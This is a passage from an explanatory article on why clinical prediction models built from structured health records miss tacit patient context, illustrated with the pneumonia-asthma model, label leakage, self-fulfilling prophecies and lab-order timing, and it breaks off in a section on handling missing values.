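# What clinical AI misses when it sees only the structured record

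## What a health record contains and how a model learns from it

An electronic health record is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on each patient. The structured record is the part made up of coded fields that a computer can read directly: diagnosis and billing codes, orders, medications, vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and test values. The rest is free text, such as doctors' notes and discharge letters, along with images and occasionally recordings of speech.

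Since the 1990s researchers have used health records to build models that estimate a patient's risk of death, infection or readmission. Hospitals now run some of these models in the background and show the results to staff as alerts. Many of the models use only the structured record, because programs can easily process numbers and codes in fixed fields, whereas free text was hard to use for a long time.

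Staff at the bedside work with more than that. They notice that a patient looks frightened, or hear from a relative that nobody at home can help with the tablets. The tacit context of a patient's care is what staff know and use but do not enter in a coded field. How much a model loses without it depends on the task. In a guide for people who build hospital prediction models, *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) estimate that nurses and doctors have "slightly more information" than the system holds. They add that coded data may well be enough for particular predictions, since the same data are good enough to support daily care. Other researchers compared records with what happened in the room and found a wider gap.

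### From the bedside to the database

Ruth Keller, an invented patient aged 71, comes to an emergency department on a Saturday evening with a cough and a fever. Her daughter tells the nurse that her mother has been muddled since lunch and is not herself. Ruth's skin is grey. In conversation, the nurse learns that Ruth's husband died in the spring, that he used to sort her tablets, and that she now takes her heart medicine every other day to make the packet last. The nurse enters a temperature of 38.4 °C, a pulse of 108 and a blood pressure of 104/62, feels uneasy, and checks on her twice in the next half hour.

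The doctor hears crackles in her chest, suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and orders an X-ray, blood cultures and antibiotics. Each order enters the database with a code and a time. The suspicion has no field, although the pattern of orders partly reveals it. The doctor's note, typed towards the end of the shift, mentions the cough, the crackles and the daughter's remark about confusion, and a template adds that all other systems are negative. The husband, the tablets and the nurse's two extra visits appear nowhere in the record.

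Even the times in the database are approximate. Albu and colleagues describe a nurse who carries out a task at 9:12, records it at 11:31 after finishing the round, and keeps the software's default time of 8:00. A model that learns from the stored time will treat the entry as available at 8:00, three and a half hours before a live system could have received it.

Keller's diagnosis codes come last. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* describes the usual procedure in American hospitals. After a stay, a certified coder reads the chart and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases, a catalogue of more than 120,000 entries. An algorithm then converts the codes into a payment group. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has paid hospitals by payment group since 1983. If the coder enters pneumonia and leaves out sepsis, Keller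 will count as not having sepsis in every later dataset that relies on the codes.

### A by-product of care

A health record therefore describes what staff do as well as the patient's condition. The order for Keller's blood culture, for example, reflects her doctor's judgement, and only the result describes her blood. Staff also write for readers other than the next clinician. In the United States the record determines what a clinic can bill, and courts may consult it.

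These purposes affect what the record contains. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) traces part of the problem of inaccurate notes to 1995, when the US agency that runs Medicare tied payment to documentation. Electronic systems later made it easy to fill a note with automatic text. The study compared the notes of nine emergency physicians in training with what observers saw and heard while shadowing them through 180 patient encounters. Recordings confirmed 38.5% of the body systems that the physicians had documented asking about, and observation confirmed 53.2% of the documented examinations that it could have verified.

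The excess varied with the part of the body examined. When patients came with an abdominal or genitourinary complaint, the observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, but 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations. The notes were therefore fairly reliable about the region related to the complaint and much less so about the rest, and a program that reads all the fields alike cannot make that distinction. However, the study included only nine trainees from one residency programme, and three others withdrew their data after learning its purpose.

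Notes also omit things said during the visit. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared the notes from 49 primary care visits at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) clinics with transcripts of the filmed visits. When the clinician was the first to raise a psychosocial matter, such as food insecurity, 92% of notes included it, compared with 45% when the patient raised it first. These omissions occurred in the free text, before anyone reduced the visit to codes.

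Coding also introduces errors. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* found that 66.8% of the codes clinicians assigned in four public emergency departments in Tasmania were accurate and 4.3% were incorrect, with the rest in between. The reviewers agreed about accuracy only 69.3% of the time, which suggests that some diagnoses have no single right code. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* cites validation studies in which coded data identified from 36% to 94% of true heart attacks.

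Billing can also make the errors systematic. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of albumin, a fluid that doctors sometimes add to cheaper salt solutions when treating sepsis. Because albumin is expensive, patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis. Among patients who receive just the cheaper fluids, only the most severe cases get the code. An analyst who selects patients by that code will compare a mixed group with a very sick one and overestimate albumin's benefit.

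### How a model learns

To train a prediction model, developers arrange past patients in a table. Each row is a patient, or a patient at a given hour. The columns hold the inputs, such as age, pulse and test values, and one further column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. In a simple model the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on each receive a weight, and the predicted risk is

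p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)).

Training searches for the weights that minimize the average penalty. The penalty is −log p for a patient who has the label and −log(1 − p) for one who does not, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty. Larger models replace the weighted sum with a more elaborate function, but they are trained in a similar way. Sepsis enters the calculation only as a column of ones and zeros.

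That column is often a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for what people care about. A billing code for sepsis is a proxy for sepsis, and the cost of a patient's care can be a proxy for how much care the patient needs. A model may predict its proxy very well and still fail to do what the hospital bought it to do.

The inputs can mislead too. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to the disease. Doutreligne and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on surgical marks in the photographs. Doctors mark lesions that already worry them, so the marks predict cancer in the clinic's archive but don't help with unmarked skin. This is also an example of label leakage, which occurs when a model makes predictions from data that exist only because clinicians already suspect or are treating the condition. Albu and colleagues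 describe a more extreme case, in which a model predicts death at the moment when staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. The model's predictions will be excellent, but everyone in the room will already expect the patient to die.

Models also perform worse over time and in new places. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Different patients can cause it, but so can a change in record-keeping alone. Albu and colleagues list a ward that adopts new software years after its neighbours, a switch from one edition of the disease codes to the next, and nurses who stop recording an item to save time. The usual way to measure the effect is external validation, a test on patients from a place or period not used in training. This test won't detect a shortcut that works at both the training hospital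 and the test hospital.

### When a value is missing

No hospital measures everything in every patient. Some gaps arise by chance, such as when a laboratory drops a sample. Others arise from how work is organised. Albu and colleagues note that nurses record some items less often at weekends, when fewer nurses are working. Neither kind of gap depends on how ill the patient is, and a developer can often fill it with an estimate with little harm. But when a doctor orders no lactate test because the patient looks well, the missing value carries information about the patient. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

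Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured how closely the amount of data in a patient's record tracks illness. They judged health by the grade that anaesthetists give each patient before a procedure, because it draws on direct examination as well as the files and so does not depend on a full record. Among 10,000 patients, those with severe, constantly life-threatening disease had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results in the preceding year as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. The comparison controlled for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and other factors. A researcher who includes only patients with plenty of data will therefore study a sicker population than the one the hospital serves.

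A thin record can belong to a very sick patient. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) used 18,715 cases from a New York hospital to reproduce an established severity index for pneumonia, which sorts patients into five classes. The class that should have been the healthiest had almost twice the death rate of the next one. When the researchers read the charts, they found that some patients had arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department before anyone had spent much time documenting their symptoms, so they looked healthy in the data. Stricter selection rules brought the results into line with the index but discarded about 90% of the cases, and the researchers acknowledge that without the older study behind the index, it would have been hard to tell which version to trust.

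### How researchers measure performance

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, the alert would flag 18 of the 30 patients with sepsis and about 116 of the 970 without it.

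| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | about 116 | about 134 |
| No alert | 12 | about 854 | about 866 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 18 out of about 134, or roughly 13%. A nurse who answers every alert will find sepsis about once in seven or eight visits. The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. On a ward where 300 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 180 true alerts and 84 false ones, a positive predictive value of 68%. Accuracy is of little use when the condition is rare, because a program that never raised an alert would be correct for 97% of the original 1,000 patients.

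Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold at which the alert fires. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. In the example there are 30 × 970 = 29,100 such pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction that the model ranks correctly. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is perfect.

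The AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores, so it does not measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. Calibration does. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients assigned a 10% risk will turn out to have the condition. Halving every predicted risk would not change the AUROC, but it would make the model unreliable for deciding whom to treat at a given level of risk.

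All of these measures are calculated as if the labels were correct. If Keller had sepsis but the coder left it out of her chart, the model's correct flag counts as a false alarm. Better scores on the same labels cannot reveal such errors.

### An early warning, and the human comparison

Concern about what the data leave out predates current models. Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini (2017) argued in *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, an opinion article in JAMA, that decision-support systems draw attention to what can be recorded as data and away from what is hard to describe. They wrote that relying on such systems means treating digital data as "reliable and complete representations" of the patient, and that psychological, relational, social and organisational matters were likely to be overlooked. Their main example was a pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective.

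The article makes two claims, and the first has better evidence. The pneumonia case demonstrates that a model can go wrong for lack of context. The second claim is that doctors who work with such systems will lose interest in what the record omits, and eventually lose some of their skill in assessing it. For this, the article could cite only related findings, such as a study in which the diagnostic accuracy of 30 residents fell from 57% to 48% when electrocardiograms came with wrong computer readings. That is evidence of excessive trust in a machine, but it does not show that anyone stopped asking about a patient's home life. McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017) replied within weeks in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?*, granting that the concerns might be appropriate but disputing the argument.

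The warning also assumes that doctors attend to context when left to themselves. Saul Weiner and Alan Schwartz, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, had already tested this. Between 2007 and 2009, they and their colleagues sent actors, unannounced and posing as patients, to 111 internists at 14 practices. The actors presented variants of four cases. In one case, a patient with worsening asthma hinted at two possible complications, one biomedical (acid reflux) and one contextual (being unable to afford the inhaler). Depending on the variant, a doctor who followed up the hints would find one, both or neither.

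The doctors followed up 63% of the biomedical hints and 51% of the contextual ones. Their plans were free of error in 73% of visits without complications, 38% of those with a biomedical complication, 22% of those with a contextual complication, and 9% of those with both. These figures don't show how often doctors make errors in ordinary practice, because the researchers built an opportunity for error into every visit and used only four cases. But the doctors were experienced and could have got the information by asking.

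Weiner and Schwartz call this kind of failure a contextual error, meaning a plan that fits the medical facts but is wrong for the patient's circumstances. *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) defines a patient's context as everything relevant to care that is "expressed outside of the boundaries of their skin" and divides it into ten domains, including access to care, social support, competing responsibilities, finances and emotional state. Researchers now look for contextual errors in the answers of language models too.

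In that study, real patients carried hidden recorders into appointments with 139 resident physicians at two VA clinics. The physicians had agreed to be recorded but didn't know which visits would be. Coders checked first the medical record and then the recordings for red flags, such as a missed appointment or a rise in blood sugar, and found 548 in 403 visits. The residents asked about 32% of the flags overall, but only 17% of the missed appointments. Their questions and patients' own remarks revealed 208 contextual factors, and the residents adapted the plan to 123 of them (59%). Among cases with a known outcome, the original problem improved in 71% of those where the residents adapted the plan and 46% of those where they did not. The study was observational, so part of the difference may reflect which patients had problems that a doctor could solve.

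Many of the warning signs were in coded fields, such as an HbA1c value (a measure of long-term blood sugar) above 8% or an uncollected prescription. The explanation, such as a move to the night shift, came out only when somebody asked or the patient spoke up. A model restricted to the structured record could in principle learn to spot the warning signs, but it could not recover the reason for them, and the right response depends on that reason.

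*Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) analyses 4,496 recorded visits with 666 clinicians from a later, much larger programme at six VA centres. The clinicians addressed 67% of known contextual factors before receiving feedback on their recordings and 72% afterwards. Both figures, like the 59% in the earlier study, somewhat overstate how well clinicians did, because factors that nobody mentioned could not be counted. Clinicians outside American veterans' clinics seem to have similar difficulty. In the Dutch interview study *On paper it was a surgical success*, all the hospital specialists considered an early conversation about context essential, but they struggled to use it systematically.

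A fair evaluation would therefore compare a clinical model with clinicians as they practise, who overlook much of what their patients could tell them. But unlike a model confined to coded fields, clinicians can ask questions, and patients sometimes volunteer the information unasked. In the 2020 study, 821 of the 2,985 contextual factors came up without the clinician asking.

Doctors' mistakes also enter the data, where they are hard to find. *Uncharted territory*, by Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues, put the cost of missed and unnecessary care in 399 of the actors' visits at about $174,000. A reviewer with only the medical records, including the notes, could have identified $8,745 of that, or 5%. Schwartz and Weiner own a company that offers this kind of undercover assessment, so they have an interest in the result, but the reason for the low figure is easy to follow. A doctor who does not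 learn that a patient cannot afford insulin will write that blood sugar was high and that the dose was raised, which looks like correct treatment in the record. A model trained to imitate such decisions would learn to raise the dose, and an evaluation against the same records would count that as correct.

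## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

The pneumonia model that Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini used as their main example came from a mid-1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh. Some patients with pneumonia need a hospital bed, but many others recover at home on antibiotics, more comfortably and at far lower cost. The project's doctors and computer scientists wanted a model to estimate each arriving patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send the others home.

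*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of building a model to predict whether a pneumonia patient would die in hospital. The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. The 46 inputs included age, pulse, blood tests, X-ray findings and a history of asthma. Each model picked out a given share of the test patients as likely survivors, and its error rate was the percentage of those patients who had died. When the models picked about 30% of the patients, each had an error rate below 1.5%. For shares from 10% to 60%, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

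None of the 46 inputs described treatment, and every patient in the data had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that using the predictions for admission decisions requires assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

### The rule and the decision against the neural network

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules that a person could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets, this method learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the original team, writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team asked the doctors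 about the rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma probably watched their breathing and sought help early, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, some directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, whose hundreds of interacting weights cannot be interpreted one by one. The team assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for example by removing the asthma input or retraining without those patients, but they rejected the network because it might contain similar patterns that no readable rule had exposed. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, the weighted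 sum described in the previous section. It also treated asthma as lowering risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

The choice probably reduced accuracy only slightly. Caruana and colleagues report that the network had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on the other. The larger gap matches the results in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which tested 11 models on 686 patients from a newer study. In that paper, the AUROC for logistic regression fell from 0.828 with 1,200 training patients to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. The readable rules scored 0.851 and the network 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant.

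### A model that doctors can edit

Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

where p is again the predicted risk and each f is a curve, learned from the data, that takes the place of a fixed weight. A few terms cover pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. Since the model only adds the terms together, a doctor can look at each one as a graph of how far that input raises or lowers the risk. The model reached an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method that combines many decision trees.

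The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. To repair the model, a doctor can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended investigating further. In a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana advised developers to keep such inputs in the model. If they dropped asthma and retrained, the model could learn part of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing, where a reviewer would be less likely to spot it.

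Editing is a limited remedy, however. Deleting the asthma term treats asthma as harmless, and to redraw it, the doctor has to guess a number that the data do not supply. Reviewers will also correct only what looks wrong to them. In the same model, the risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, which would increase their risk of death, although the jump could also be an artefact. Most reviewers expect risk to rise with age, so they could accept the curve even if it partly reflects less treatment.

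### How well the explanation is documented

Little published evidence supports the asthma story. Caruana and colleagues cite Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, for the rule-learning method, but the asthma rule does not appear in that paper, whose examples concern age, blood oxygen and blood pressure. The 1997 comparison mentions asthma only as an input. The 2005 study presents the neural network as the best model and estimates that following its recommendations could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. It does not discuss a decision to reject the network over asthma. The account of that decision therefore comes from a participant writing about 20 years later.

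The pattern is well supported because it reappeared in the additive model fitted to the original data. The explanation is less certain. The 2015 paper states as fact that asthma patients usually went directly to intensive care, but it gives no admission rates and cites no source, and Caruana's 2017 account qualifies the claim with "probably". None of the project's papers tests the explanation by comparing the care of patients with and without asthma.

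At least two other processes could have produced the pattern. Doctors may have admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia as a precaution. Asthma patients in hospital would then die less often than other inpatients even without extra treatment. The database also recorded asthma as absent whenever the chart did not mention it. A patient who died before anyone took a history would count as not having asthma, much like the patients in Hripcsak and colleagues' study who looked healthy because they died so soon.

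Some indirect evidence comes from another lung infection. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*, a study of American patients in 2009, found that 61% of those with asthma received steroids, compared with 29% of those without. But the two groups were about equally likely to receive antiviral drugs within two days of admission (86% and 87%). This fits the idea that asthma patients get more treatment, but not that they get all of it sooner. The study also covers a different illness, two decades after the pneumonia cases.

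Whichever explanation is right, a low death rate among asthma patients in hospital does not show that they would be safe at home.

### An accurate prediction that leads to a harmful decision

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 of whom have asthma. Without intensive care, 20% of the asthma patients would die. The hospital gives all of them intensive care, which cuts their risk to 5%. The other 900 patients receive ordinary care, and 10% of them die. In total, 95 patients die, 5 with asthma and 90 without.

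A model trained on these records will predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else. These predictions are perfectly calibrated. But if the hospital uses them to save intensive care beds, it will move the asthma patients to ordinary care because their predicted risk is lowest. Twenty of them will then die instead of five, and total deaths will rise from 95 to 110. The model predicts risk under the care patients received in these records, but the hospital needs to know their risk under ordinary care.

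The model estimated risk under current practice, which is an average over the treatments that patients receive:

risk under current practice = (share treated × risk if treated) + (share untreated × risk if untreated).

For asthma patients at this hospital, the correct prediction is (1 × 5%) + (0 × 20%) = 5%. At a second hospital that gives intensive care to a random half of its asthma patients, it would be (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 12.5%. That is two and a half times as high, even though the patients and their disease are the same.

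To decide who needs intensive care, a doctor needs separate predictions of a patient's risk with intensive care and without it. The difference between the two risks, 15 percentage points for asthma patients, is the benefit of treatment. A prediction of risk under current practice is still useful for other purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how many patients will survive, so that it can set money aside for their care, should use the model with the asthma pattern left in.

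In this example, the hospital could discover its mistake by continuing to measure the model's performance. The model predicted 5 deaths among the asthma patients, but 20 occurred. Its AUROC, already poor because it uses only one input, would fall from 0.53 to 0.45, worse than chance. In a model with 46 inputs, the same harm to a small group might barely change the overall AUROC.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

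Follow-up measurements can also miss harm completely. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm a group of patients once doctors act on it and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients as well as before. This can happen when doctors respond to a poor prognosis by withholding treatment that would have helped.

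Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are very frail. With intensive care, 40% of them die; without it, 60% would. The other 900 die at a rate of 10%. A model trained on data from current practice correctly predicts a 40% risk for the frail patients. In response, the hospital might decide that intensive care is wasted on patients with such poor prospects and stop offering it, or it might give them extra attention that reduces their risk to 20%.

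| Response to the model | Deaths among the 100 frail patients | Deaths among all 1,000 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in care | 40 | 130 | 0.62 |
| Intensive care withheld | 60 | 150 | 0.68 |
| Extra care given | 20 | 110 | 0.55 |

Withholding care from patients the model rated as high-risk kills 20 more of them and raises the AUROC, because high-risk patients now die more often. Giving them extra care saves 20 lives but lowers the AUROC. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC after deployment would keep using it in the harmful case and might abandon it in the beneficial one.

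Calibration would give some warning here, since the model predicted 40 deaths among the frail patients and 60 occurred. But if the developers retrained the model on the new records, as they might to correct for distribution shift, it would predict 60% and be well calibrated again. The records would contain no frail patients who received intensive care, so they would not show that this care used to help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because patients' outcomes at each level of predicted risk have not changed.

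### What it takes to answer the right question

One reply is that researchers can estimate risk under a specified treatment directly, either from trials or by applying causal methods to health records. The causal methods are meant to compare treated patients with untreated patients who were otherwise alike. Doutreligne and colleagues set out the assumptions this requires. The records must contain every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Similar patients must have received each of the treatments, a condition called overlap. The treatment must mean the same thing for everyone, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome.

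The 1997 pneumonia data lack overlap because they include no patients treated at home, so no method could learn from them alone how asthma patients would fare there. Cooper and colleagues recognised the problem and planned to use the newer study, which included outpatients, to predict outcomes separately for home and hospital treatment. The 2005 paper instead used those data to train the neural network with place of care as an extra outcome to predict, and estimated one overall risk for each patient. Of the 686 test patients, the network recommended home treatment for 394, of whom 132 had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues say they do not know how those 132 would have done at home, and assume their outcomes would have been the same as in hospital.

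That study also counted admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock as a bad outcome, alongside death and severe complications. Including these admissions makes it less likely that successful intensive care will make a dangerous illness look low-risk, but the label then depends partly on doctors' decisions about whom to admit.

Recording every relevant factor is the hardest requirement to meet when decisions depend on tacit context. If a doctor sends patients to intensive care because they look exhausted, and exhausted patients are more likely to die, the treated group will be sicker in a way the structured record does not show. Analysts can check overlap in the data, but not whether an important factor is missing. The same problem affects models that choose treatments, such as those trained for sepsis.

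Causal methods can still work when the records are rich enough. Doutreligne and colleagues tested them by asking whether adding albumin to cheaper fluids saves patients with sepsis. Randomised trials had found no average effect on deaths. In the records of a Boston hospital, patients given albumin were already sicker, with a mean organ failure score of 6.9 compared with 5.7 for the others. As the researchers adjusted for more of the differences between the groups, their estimates came to match the trial results. Without the trials to check against, it would have been much harder to tell when they had adjusted enough.

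In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets treatment, so researchers don't need to record every reason for it. But trials often recruit too few patients to measure effects in small groups, and some would be unethical. Cooper and colleagues rejected randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital because it would send some severely ill people home. Caruana makes the same point about asthma in a slide with the words "Not ethical to collect correct data for asthma".

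A trial of the model itself is easier to justify. The 1997 paper proposed giving randomly chosen doctors access to the predictions and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of this general kind, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Such a trial can reveal harm even if nobody knows which pattern in the model is causing it, but it would need enough asthma patients for harm to them to show up in the results.

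## Laboratory orders and nurses' charting: what the pattern of recording reveals

Every laboratory order, like the one for Ruth Keller's blood culture, leaves evidence of a clinician's judgement as well as a result. The record shows that someone ordered the test, when they ordered it, and how long it had been since anyone last ordered the same test.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much the record of a laboratory order predicts without the test result. They studied 669,452 patients who had visited either of two large Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. They used 272 common laboratory tests, one at a time, to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later.

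Their first analysis used only whether a patient had had each test, not the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having a test ordered was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gas tests showed some of the strongest associations. Patients were less likely to die if they had any of the other 22, which included tests that the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol. With so many patients, even a weak association can be statistically significant, so the count of 233 shows little about how strong the associations were. For the white blood cell count, the odds of death were 1.45 times as high among patients who had the test.

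The second analysis compared how well test results and timing predicted survival. For each test, one model received the result and any flag marking it as high or low. Another received the hour and weekday of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type. Both also received age, sex and race. The researchers could build these models for 210 tests. For 36 tests, neither model predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. For 118 of the other 174, or 68%, timing predicted survival better than the result did.

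The interval between tests was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, the result for 56 and the hour for 47. When the researchers used only one test per patient, so that there was no interval, the result was the best predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104. Much of the advantage of timing therefore seems to come from repeat testing.

### A normal result at four in the morning

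The white blood cell count, for example, often rises with infection and can fall with bone marrow failure or cancer treatment. Agniel and colleagues found that, overall, 94.3% of patients with a normal count were alive three years later, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. But they also found that the time of the test could matter more than the result.

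| Patients with a normal count | Three-year survival | Patients with an abnormal count | Survival, low count | Survival, high count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 4 am | 85.4% | Tested at 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Tested on a Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Tested less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | Tested a year or more after the last test | 97.4% | 95.3% |

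Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see patients in the middle of the night only if they are sick, and rarely repeat a white cell count within a day unless they are worried. If so, the hour of the order is indirect evidence of an examination and a judgement that nobody entered in a coded field.

Worry is only part of the explanation. ACP Hospitalist's *Most daily blood draws were collected during traditional sleep hours* (2023) describes an American teaching hospital where staff took about 39% of blood samples on ordinary wards between 4 and 6:59 am. At such a hospital, an early morning test may mean only that the patient was an inpatient during the daily blood draw. Agniel and colleagues checked for this by separating inpatients from other patients, which explained some but not all of the association with the hour. At the teaching hospital, the usual collection time also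 moved slightly later over three years, so a model that relied on the hour could have become less accurate there without any change in the patients.

Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models and note that a fuller one would include diagnoses, drugs and smoking. The timing of tests might add less to such a model. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so part of the association with the hour of the test may be biological.

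Like the asthma pattern, the time of a test cannot guide care, because delaying a blood test until the afternoon would not improve a patient's chances.

### Predicting from what doctors do

Kohane and Weber later worked on a study that used no measurements. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) trained models on billing charges from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The charges list the tests, drugs and procedures that a patient received, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. The models also used basic facts about the patient and the admission, and made their predictions at the end of the first calendar day.

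A reader can infer much of what the doctors were thinking from a patient's bill. One patient's first-day charges include a heart tracing, two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), aspirin, heparin and a bed with heart monitoring. Anyone with clinical training could guess that the doctors suspected a heart attack.

The researchers compared their AUROCs with the best published results from models that used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

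| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

For deaths, the charge model ranked 11% of pairs wrongly, more than twice the full-record model's 5%, so Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues are generous in calling the two kinds of model close in performance. But the charge models were at a disadvantage, because they had only half an hour of data on a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, whereas the full-record models always had 24 hours. The comparison is also only approximate, because the two sets of models covered different patients and hospitals.

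Similar scores also don't prove that the full-record models depend on doctors' actions. A falling blood pressure and the drug that a doctor orders to raise it can each predict death, and a model with access to both might use either. But similar scores do mean that a high AUROC alone doesn't show that a model has found something the doctors had missed. The same objection applies to a sepsis alert that responds to antibiotics ordered by a doctor who already suspects sepsis. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that a model should have to beat the charge-only results before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients.

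They also describe how such a model could mislead. A doctor orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and she rules the condition out. The model may still rate the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why, her behaviour no longer matches the data used to train the model, and its predictions may get worse.

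For other purposes, it doesn't matter where the signal comes from. A hospital manager planning next week's staffing needs to know how sick the inpatients are as a group, and can estimate this easily from the doctors' collective judgement, as reflected in the bills.

### Four ways to handle a missing value

Developers have to decide how to handle a missing result when nobody ordered the test. The main options are to drop the patient, fill in a value, add a column that marks the result as missing, or use a method that accepts missing values.

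In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 emergency patients, doctors order a lactate test for the 200 who look ill. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The level is high in 80 of those tested, 32 of whom die, and normal in the other 120, 8 of whom die. Of the 800 who look well and are not tested, 16 die.

If the developers drop every patient without a lactate value, the model learns only from the 200 who looked ill. It predicts a 40% risk of death for a high result and 6.7% for a normal one. These predictions are right for patients like those 200, but the model has learned nothing about the other 800 and cannot score them.

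The second option, imputation, fills the gap with a plausible value. The simplest choice is the median of the known results, which here is normal. The model then groups the 120 patients who had a normal result with the 800 who had no test, and predicts a risk of 24 in 920, or 2.6%, for all of them. This is much too low for a patient who looks ill and has a normal lactate. More elaborate methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other data. Multiple imputation does this several times with random variation and averages the resulting predictions.

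The third option keeps the filled-in value but adds a missing indicator, a column that contains 1 if the test is missing and 0 otherwise. In the example, the model becomes

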